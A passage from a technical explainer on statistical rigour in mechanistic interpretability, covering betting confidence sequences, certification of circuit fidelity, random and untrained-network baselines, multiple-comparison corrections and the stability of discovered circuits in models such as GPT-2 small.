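If θ equals m, the expected value of Y − m is zero, so every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. This remains true if the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the chance of ever reaching 20 is p, the expected capital is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, which is Ville's inequality. The 95% confidence sequence therefore consists, at each n, of all values m against which the gambler has less than 20. The probability that it ever excludes the true mean is at most 5%.

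#### A game worked by hand

Let Y be 1 when a simplified network disagrees with the full one and 0 when they agree. A researcher wants to show that the disagreement rate is below 0.10, and the networks agree on every run. Asiaee's betting rule starts at zero, adjusts the bet in the direction that would have made money, and limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5. Against m = 0.10, the game goes as follows:

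| Run | Bet | Capital multiplied by | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.220 | 1.022 | 1.022 |
| 3 | −0.433 | 1.043 | 1.066 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.119 |
| … | −0.5 | 1.05 | … |
| 63 | −0.5 | 1.05 | 19.9 |
| 64 | −0.5 | 1.05 | 20.9 |

The researcher can stop after 64 runs. Hoeffding's sequence would take 889 runs to rule out 0.10 with the same perfect results.

A disagreement at the full bet multiplies the capital by 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and it then takes 13 agreements to recover the loss. If the disagreement rate is exactly 0.10, the expected multiplier per bet is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the expected capital stays the same.

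The largest possible bet against 0.10, −1/0.9, would finish sooner if every run agreed. It multiplies the capital by 1.11 after each agreement, so the capital reaches 20 after 29 runs, the same number of successes that the zero-failure bound needs to rule out a failure rate of 10%. But a single disagreement would reduce the capital to zero permanently. With the smaller bet, the test takes longer but can continue after occasional failures.

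#### Why low variance helps

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also construct intervals for a fixed n. For one of these, the half-width in large samples approaches

σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This equals Hoeffding's half-width when σ is 0.5, the largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1. If two models agree on 99% of runs, σ is only 0.10, so the interval is a fifth as wide and the same precision takes about 25 times fewer runs. The method doesn't need to know σ beforehand, because the bets adapt to the scores.

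They also give a version for drawing without replacement from a finite list, such as the million pairs of the addition network, which produces tighter intervals as the sample covers more of the list. Betting still requires independence between templates. The bets are fair only if the expected value of the next score, given the earlier scores, is still θ. This fails when several scores come from the same template, because the earlier ones predict the later ones.

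### Certifying simplified networks

In 2026, Asiaee combined these tools in a framework called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher declares the input distribution, the intervention distribution, a bounded score and a threshold, then runs interventions until the lower confidence limit reaches the threshold or the budget runs out. The framework evaluates a circuit or simplified network that another method has produced.

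Asiaee applied it to simplified versions of the digit classifier described earlier. One version uses learned affine functions to merge units, and another keeps the units whose activations vary most. The table gives the number of runs needed to certify each at 95% confidence, with 256 of the 512 hidden units retained and the activation of each swapped with probability 0.1:

| Simplified network | Estimated fidelity | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting | 0.95, Hoeffding |
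|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine merging | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 342 | 9,849 |
| Most variable units | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 252 | 6,888 |
| All 512 units kept | 1.000 | 64 | 889 | 125 | 4,172 |

Betting was 13 to 33 times faster in these cases. It also certified some networks that Hoeffding's sequence could not certify within 10,000 runs. An affine version with only 64 units had an estimated fidelity of 0.929, and betting took 1,813 runs to establish that its true fidelity was above 0.90.

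The number of runs needed for certification is a poor way to rank networks. As the worked example shows, this betting rule needs at least 64 runs at a threshold of 0.90, so the network with the most variable units, which took 64, must have had no disagreements. A network that disagrees on 1% of runs has a 53% chance of completing 64 runs without a disagreement. Certification at 0.90 therefore cannot distinguish the network with the most variable units from the full network, although the longer runs for 0.95 do suggest a difference.

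When the swap probability was 0.5, no simplified network came close to certification. The best, again the one with the most variable units, had an estimated fidelity of 0.689. The certificates in the table hold only for the mild interventions, where the swap probability was 0.1.

#### Coverage under repeated checks

To test the guarantee, Asiaee estimated one network's disagreement rate from 100,000 runs and then repeated the sampling experiment 500 times. In the most demanding version, the experimenter checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped the first time it excluded a value chosen beforehand. These are the shares of experiments in which the interval contained the true rate when sampling stopped:

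| Nominal confidence | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 100% | 93.0% |

Both methods met the guarantee. Hoeffding's intervals never missed the true value, so they could be narrower and still provide 90% coverage. A proof already establishes the guarantee, so the simulation mainly shows that the code is correct and how close each method's error rate comes to the permitted 10%.

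### What a certified 0.90 means for a circuit

Asiaee also evaluated five sets of attention heads for IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring each set in corrupted runs and averaging the clipped recovery fraction. With 2,000 runs, the results were as follows:

| Heads | Mean recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
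| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The numbers of runs are for the betting interval, which had a half-width of about 0.005 after 2,000 runs. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 0.070, which was too wide to certify 0.90 for the sets of three and seven heads.

All five sets pass at 0.90 after about the same number of runs. The certificate is correct in each case, but it is no reason to prefer 13 heads to three. The ten additional heads raise mean recovery by only 0.008. All five sets also eventually pass at 0.95, so that threshold doesn't separate them either. The values in the last column differ more because certification takes much longer when the mean is only slightly above the threshold.

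The three heads are the Name Movers, so restoring their clean activations also restores the result of the earlier heads' computation that selects the name. The test therefore shows that these three activations are enough to recover the answer, but not that the three heads can compute it alone or that the other ten are unnecessary. Showing that would require the stricter test described earlier, which corrupts everything outside the circuit and has its own θ.

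A mean of 0.964 could in principle hide a small group of total failures, for example if recovery were 0 on 3.6% of prompts and 1 on the others. The narrow interval makes this unlikely. Such a split would give a standard deviation of 0.19, and even the ordinary normal interval for 2,000 scores would then have a half-width of 0.008, which is wider than the one reported. Recovery must have been more uniform than that, although clipping could still hide overshoot.

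### Sampling where failures are likely

Once a few failures have appeared, a researcher may want to try more interventions like them. This changes the intervention distribution, so the plain average no longer estimates θ. Importance weights correct for the change. Let Π(i) be the probability of intervention i under the declared distribution and q(i) its probability under the distribution actually used. The researcher multiplies each score by

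w(i) = Π(i) / q(i)

Interventions that the new distribution favours get a weight below 1, and neglected ones get a weight above 1. A neglected intervention can have an enormous weight, and then a single result dominates the average. Asiaee prevents this by mixing the declared distribution with the distribution r that targets suspected failures:

q(i) = (1 − α)Π(i) + α r(i)

Since q(i) is never less than (1 − α)Π(i), no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.3, the maximum is 1.43.

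The weighted average is unbiased because the probabilities cancel. For a given input x, the expected weighted score is

Σ q(i) × (Π(i)/q(i)) × Y(x, i) = Σ Π(i) Y(x, i)

where both sums run over all interventions. The right-hand side is the mean score for x under the declared distribution, and averaging it over inputs gives θ. The argument works for any q that the researcher fixes before seeing the next result, so q can change after every run.

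Suppose that 90% of interventions are of type A and fail 1% of the time, while 10% are of type B and fail half the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If r always chooses type B and α is 0.3, then 63% of runs are of type A, with weight 1.43, and 37% are of type B, with weight 0.27. The unweighted failure rate would be 0.191, more than three times the true rate. The weighted failure rate is 0.63 × 0.01 × 1.43 + 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.059, which matches the true rate.

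#### Slower certification

In Asiaee's experiments, targeted sampling made certification slower. One version favoured units with large outgoing weights. Another recalculated after every 100 runs which units had been involved in disagreements, and favoured those. The table gives the median number of runs over five repetitions, using betting and α = 0.3:

| Task | Declared distribution | Large weights | Past failures |
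|---|---|---|---|
| Show that fidelity is below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that fidelity is at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

The true fidelity was about 0.55 in the first task and 0.92 in the second. Asiaee concludes that targeting helps to find failures and hurts certification. The medians support the claim about certification better than the claim about finding failures. Targeting past failures beat the declared distribution in three of five matched repetitions of the first task, but its median was higher, and five repetitions are too few to tell which is better.

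Part of the slowdown comes from rescaling the scores. Weighted scores can reach 1.43, so Asiaee divides them by 1.43 to bring them back into the range from 0 to 1. The candidate mean of 0.10 then becomes 0.07, and each agreement at the full bet increases the capital by 3.5% instead of 5%. Even with no disagreements, certifying 0.90 takes 90 runs instead of 64. For Hoeffding's sequence, the half-width is 1.43 times as large, so the same precision takes about twice as many runs.

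Targeted sampling can still be worthwhile for collecting and studying examples of failure. The researcher can then use the weights to get a valid estimate of θ from the same runs. If the only aim is to certify a high average, drawing from the declared distribution is simpler and, on this evidence, faster.

### Comparing two explanations on the same runs

A researcher comparing the faithfulness of two circuits or simplified networks can do so more efficiently by testing both on the same inputs and interventions and computing an interval for the mean of the differences, D = Y₁ − Y₂, than by computing a separate interval for each. If both do poorly on the same inputs, much of the variation cancels.

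Suppose one simplified network disagrees with the full network on 10% of runs and another on 8%, and the second disagrees only where the first does. Then D is 1 on the 2% of runs where only the first disagrees and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.02. With separate samples, the two variances add up to about 0.16. A normal interval for the difference with a half-width of 0.01 requires about 750 shared runs, compared with about 6,300 separate runs for each network. If the simplified networks tended to disagree with the full network on different inputs, pairing would increase the variance.

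D lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as before, so Hoeffding's half-width doubles. Asiaee compared affine merging with a random choice of 256 units at a swap probability of 0.5. Affine merging had a disagreement rate 0.033 lower. Hoeffding's interval had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero, while the betting interval, computed from the same data, had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded it. Both intervals were valid, so a result of "no detectable difference" can reflect a wide interval rather than two equally good explanations.

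Pairing also requires that the same intervention makes sense for both explanations. If two simplified networks keep different units, swapping "the first and fifth retained units" changes different neurons in the full network. The comparison then matches only the images, so part of the measured difference may come from one set of swaps being more disruptive than the other.

All of these intervals apply to a comparison chosen before seeing the data. Even a confidence sequence does not correct for testing 50 circuits and reporting only the best one.

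## Testing a circuit against chance

Components chosen at random may score nearly as well as a circuit, so a high score with a narrow confidence interval does not show that the circuit is special. Asiaee also certified 0.90 fidelity for the digit classifier that kept 256 of its 512 units at random, using only 249 runs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. A circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, and eight of those sets scored at least as high as the circuit.

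Learned directions also need to be compared with random ones. Swapping a random direction that the network ignores leaves the output unchanged, so it matches the algorithm on every pair where the algorithm predicts no change.

### Five tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned such comparisons into hypothesis tests. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the null is true.

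| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from 50% | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | A measure of dependence (HSIC) | The rest of the network still has information about the task |
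| Minimality | A given edge matters more than over 90% of edges added at random | Share of added edges that matter less | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than under 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | The circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit is worse than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Removing the circuit is unusually damaging |

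Shi and colleagues call the first three tests idealised. A circuit passes each of these if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, but it passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests if the data reject the null.

The independence test is a permutation test:

1. Run the full model and the network without the circuit on the same inputs, and list both sets of scores.
2. Compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the lists. It can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones.
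3. Shuffle one list so that the scores no longer belong to matching inputs, and recompute HSIC. Repeat many times.
4. Take the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the original lists as the p-value.

The minimality test needs examples of unnecessary edges, but nobody knows which edges of a circuit are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore create some by adding a random path from the network's input to its output. They remove one of the new edges, e, from the enlarged circuit C and measure the mean absolute change in the score s:

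δ(e, C) = E|s(C) − s(C without e)|

Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a distribution of δ for edges that presumably do nothing useful. The test compares each edge of the original circuit with this distribution. If some random paths do help, the standard is too high and useful edges can look unnecessary.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Earlier researchers had found four of them in trained transformers: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit, and a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two were synthetic circuits from Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights. One program reverses a sequence, and the other, described earlier, computes the share of characters that are "x".

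| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(It is clear from the text that ticks in the original results table mark passes, although the caption gives them the opposite meaning.) The docstring circuit's one pass is doubtful because the main text describes the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from the random ones.

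The synthetic circuits' perfect record is weaker support for the tests than it appears. The circuits' outputs are identical to the full model's by design, so neither ever outscores the other, and Shi and colleagues could not apply the equivalence test to them. The independence test was probably easy to pass. A constant is independent of every other variable, and a compiled network's score is nearly constant because the network makes almost no errors.

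The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input therefore fails. The test would pass a circuit that is far too strong on half the inputs and far too weak on the rest. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs and the others on 3% to 10%, so they failed, but they could still have high average faithfulness.

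Failing the minimality test had clearer practical consequences. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

### What failing to reject a null shows

A test can fail to reject a null hypothesis because the hypothesis is true or because the sample is too small. If a circuit outscores the model on two of ten inputs, the p-value of the equivalence test is 0.18 and the circuit passes. If it outscores the model on 24 of 100 inputs, the p-value is below 0.001 and the circuit fails. A researcher could therefore make a bad circuit pass the idealised tests by using a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

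The induction circuit passed the independence test and the IOI and docstring circuits failed it, although all three had an HSIC of 0.001 to three decimals. HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable. The p-values were 0.669 for induction and 0.01 for the other two. The induction data came from only 40 stretches of text, so the test may have had little power to detect dependence.

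One remedy is to let a circuit pass the equivalence test only if the whole confidence interval for its share of wins lies between 40% and 60%, which a small sample can't achieve. Another is to state how large an effect the test could have detected. Makou and colleagues did this when they found no reliable evidence that circuits for rare and common tokens worked best on their own kind of token. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so any real advantage is probably smaller than that.

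### Which random circuits to compare with

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits by adding random paths until each circuit had a chosen number of edges. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of these 100 to show that it beats at least 90% of all circuits generated this way.

How hard it is to beat a random circuit depends on how many edges the random circuit has. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random ones with 90%. Even a random circuit with 90% of the edges usually lacks something important. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Beating large random circuits therefore shows that the candidate contains most of what the task needs, but not that it has few unnecessary edges.

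The result of a partial necessity test can depend on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from outside the candidate circuit, all four discovered circuits passed. The docstring circuit failed when they drew from the whole model, which allowed a random circuit to include some of the candidate's edges.

They also found that corrupting the whole network did less damage than corrupting only the IOI or greater-than circuit when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when the values were zero. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

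#### Stricter comparisons since 2024

Later work has used random controls that match the circuit more closely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with random sets that have the same number of each type of component, such as attention heads or neuron blocks. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks usually did more damage than removing such a set, though the difference was small for a task on Boolean logic. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with another method. The circuits shared many components, mostly neuron blocks, that matter for nearly everything the model does. Removing a circuit can therefore do much more damage than removing a random set, even if the circuit isn't specific to its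 task. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

Comparing only circuits of equal size can reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two circuits for the same behaviour support different claims about where the model performs it. With all sizes pooled, 73% of discovered pairs and 68% of random pairs supported different claims, so the discovered circuits looked less consistent than chance. But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they always support the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the rates were 27% for discovered pairs and 42% for random pairs.

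Méloux and colleagues point out that all these tests treat the circuit as fixed, so they don't account for uncertainty in the search that produced it.

### Untrained networks

A random circuit in a trained network is still part of a network that has learned the task. Another comparison applies the whole method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard analyses, they found regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

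The paper lists similar results from interpretability:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly determined the output, can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights.
- Probes recover information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, the vectors that represent words.
- Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.
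- Exhaustive searches of toy models find many incompatible circuits and algorithms for the same behaviour, even in random networks.
- Causal abstraction methods can in general match an algorithm to a random network, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025.

The proposed null hypothesis is that the explanation is no better than the method would produce from random computation. To test it, a researcher randomises the weights of the network B times, runs the complete method on each version, and computes

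p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network among the possible outcomes and prevents a p-value of zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so 20 are enough for a basic test.

Méloux and co-authors applied this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none could be statistically distinguished from probes on 100 randomised versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. Much of the information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the probes with random networks instead of guessing avoids crediting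 the trained layers with that information and measures how much they add.

These experiments did not involve interventions, and the test is harder to apply to circuits. An untrained network can't do IOI, so its clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal. This puts a number close to zero in the denominator of any faithfulness ratio, which makes the ratio very unstable. Milder forms of randomisation, which Méloux and co-authors also suggest, may work better. Examples are re-randomising one block, rotating the activations at the layer being studied, or using a partly trained version of the model. Each tests a different null, so researchers have to state which one they used.

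### Searching through many components

It is easy to repeat the salmon researchers' mistake when scanning a network. If someone computes a 95% interval for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true effect, about seven intervals will miss on average. The heads with the most extreme estimates are the most likely to have intervals that miss, and they are also the ones a researcher reports.

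The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of comparisons K. All K intervals then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if their errors are related. With Hoeffding's bound, a half-width of ε takes

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

runs per component. For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, one head needs 738 runs, but each of 144 heads needs 1,732. The requirement grows slowly with K, and for all 36,864 neurons it would be 2,841 runs each. Most of the cost comes from the number of components rather than the correction, since scanning the heads takes 249,408 patched runs in total.

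#### Fresh data for the final test

A researcher can avoid most of these runs by selecting heads on one sample and testing them on another. Suppose the first scan uses 100 prompts for each head and picks the ten heads with the largest estimates. The second sample then has to support only ten intervals, which takes 1,199 runs per head. The two stages together take 26,390 runs, about a tenth as many as the full scan. The intervals are valid however unreliable the first scan was, because the new prompts didn't influence the selection. But the second stage can't recover an important head that the first one missed.

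Whole circuits can also be selected on one set of examples and tested on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selects components using 1,000 examples and uses 200 others to measure the damage from removing them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size by how often they reproduce the full model's answers on a separate set of prompts. A researcher who keeps revising a circuit after looking at its test score is selecting on the test data too, and needs a fresh sample for the final evaluation.

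#### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the probability of even one false positive. For a scan meant to produce a list of promising heads, it may be enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries on the list. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits this rate when the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way. The p-values for head effects measured on the same prompts may not satisfy this condition.

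Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, removed the condition by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The gambler's capital in a betting confidence sequence is an example. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least

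K / (αk)

It then rejects the nulls with the k largest e-values. The false discovery rate is at most α, no matter how the e-values depend on each other.

Suppose a researcher tests 144 simplified networks against a disagreement rate of 0.10, using the betting game worked by hand earlier. For a single network, the capital has to reach 20, which takes 64 runs without a disagreement. With the Bonferroni correction, it has to reach 144/0.05 = 2,880, which takes 165 such runs. With e-BH, ten networks can qualify together if each reaches a capital of 288, which takes 118 such runs.

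According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee also holds when the researcher uses the results to decide when to stop. The guarantee comes with lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so the procedure misses real effects it could have reported. Wang and Ramdas themselves expect p-values to detect more effects when the p-values' assumptions hold.

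Interpretability researchers have barely begun to use these methods. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a related form of false-discovery control to features of the small model Pythia-70M on a sentiment task. For scans of circuits and components, Asiaee recommends the Bonferroni correction for now and names e-values as the next step.

None of these corrections helps if the null hypothesis is uninteresting. Few heads have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts, a test against zero would correctly flag nearly every head. A null such as "the mean effect is below 0.05" gives a more useful list of heads.

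### Networks with known circuits

Random baselines can show that a circuit is better than chance, but not which of its edges are wrong. Researchers can count those errors only in networks whose circuits they know in advance. Tracr provides such networks, but they are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and a method that exploits this sparsity could do well on them and badly on other networks.

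Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The training penalises three kinds of error:

- The network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- An interchange intervention on a component in the circuit has a different result from the same intervention on the program.
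- An interchange intervention on a component outside the circuit changes the answer.

They added the third penalty to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can also affect the output, which would make the supposedly known circuit incomplete. They trained the main 16 networks until no intervention in the validation data produced an error of the second or third kind.

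They used these 16 networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had been inconclusive. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly, which supports averaging gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at one point.

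The *InterpBench* networks are still an easy test in one important respect, because their training penalises backup heads. If a backup head restored the original answer after an intervention on the circuit, the network would no longer match the program. GPT-2 small has many backup heads, so a method that does well on *InterpBench* can still miss components whose effects are hidden by self-repair.

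Testing a method on known mechanisms can also show whether its negative results are informative. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models. The method that had found no reliable functional difference between circuits for rare and common tokens did find one here. It can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

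## Whether new samples yield the same circuit

A circuit can beat every random baseline and still depend on the prompts used to find it, so repeating the search with new prompts from the same population may give different edges. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change in this way. A typical method estimates each edge's effect on every prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the edges whose averages pass a cut-off. A small error in the data changes the averages only slightly, but that can be enough to add or remove an edge whose average is near the cut-off.

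### Five edges near the cut-off

Suppose a method keeps the ten edges with the highest average scores. Eight edges score far above the rest, and five others compete for the last two places. Each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean, so with 100 prompts the standard error is about 0.005. Two researchers who each draw 100 prompts might get these invented averages:

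| Edge | True mean | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.107 (kept) |
| B | 0.102 | 0.108 (kept) | 0.099 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.104 (kept) |
| D | 0.098 | 0.103 (kept) | 0.094 |
| E | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.101 |

No average is off by more than 0.006, but the two researchers choose different edges for both places. They would need far more data to choose reliably between B and C. If the two scores vary independently, they would need about 5,000 prompts for the difference between the scores to be twice its standard error.

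The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

In the example, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edge in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges have an index of only 1/3.

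The overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a network's edges have an expected index of about 0.005. *Circuit Condensation* therefore compares the overlap with that of random sets of the same sizes. Across random seeds, its IOI circuits had a median overlap of 0.53, 205 times the chance level. Its docstring circuits had a higher overlap, 0.76, but this was only 45 times chance. For IOI, the larger circuit typically contained 93% of the smaller one's edges, so much of the mismatch came from a difference in size.

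A second measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It can be used to compare the spread of quantities on different scales. The coefficient is 0.5 for the edges in the example. Méloux and colleagues found about the same value for exact effects, but often found values above 1 for EAP estimates. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision.

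### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested how this variation affects whole circuits by running EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than. To imitate sampling error, they used the bootstrap: they drew 100 datasets with replacement from the original one and repeated the whole search on each. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

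| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Coefficient of variation of overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this standard, with a circuit of a single edge and an overlap of 1. The other seven had overlaps between 0.33 and 0.69.

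A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. On the original IOI data, EAP-IG found a seven-edge circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, and would fall below the threshold.

#### Resampled data and new data

Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it did. This is odd because a bootstrap resample approximates a new sample of the same size, so the average scores should vary by about the same amount in both cases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This does not explain why new datasets gave a higher overlap, since they contain sampling noise too.

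The mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap either. The average for paraphrased prompts covers only five of the eight combinations, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. The gap is wider when all three averages are restricted to those five, with a mean overlap of 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

For IOI in the two Llama models, the mean circuit error was 0.66 and 0.69 with the bootstrap, but 0.15 and 0.22 with new datasets. A single search on the original dataset gave nearly the same errors as the bootstrap, 0.65 and 0.69, so resampling did not cause the high errors. The original IOI data or the way the researchers processed it therefore seems to differ from the new datasets by more than chance. If the new datasets were larger than the original, for example, their averages would be more precise and the circuits would overlap more.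 *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in vision transformers, the overlap between circuits from repeated searches rose steadily as the number of images per search increased from 8 to 128. A fair comparison would use the same number of prompts from the same generator for both procedures.

#### Changing the method or the intervention

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, they tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with a median circuit for the set. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI. In GPT-2 small, they found 330 greater-than circuits using different settings. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one of these circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

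Circuits with little overlap often had the same score. In the instruction-tuned model, five of the seven IOI circuits had a circuit error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence to two digits, though they ranged from 3 to 12 edges. The model might contain several equivalent circuits. Or all five may be too small to account for much of the behaviour, so that which edges they contain hardly affects the score.

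Another experiment corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the coefficient of variation of the overlap peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. Each amplitude defines a different θ, so the circuit can change with the amplitude even if every estimate is exact.

### Different templates

A better scoring method can reduce the instability. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit with each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this for three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, treating each sentence template separately. Circuits from their method, CEAP, overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

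They separated the templates because prompts with different wording gave very different circuits. For this comparison, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template for the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

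Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms, one for each kind of template. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the task can be worded in countless ways. They considered whether sparse models, which have few non-zero weights, might be forced to use one algorithm for all templates. In these models, circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore simply be because each component has more functions.

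They cite the 2025 version of the study by Méloux and colleagues as earlier evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. In the 2026 version, paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did. The two experiments are hard to compare, because one found a circuit for each prompt and the other averaged scores over whole datasets, which can blend the circuits of several templates into one.

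### Different edges, same behaviour

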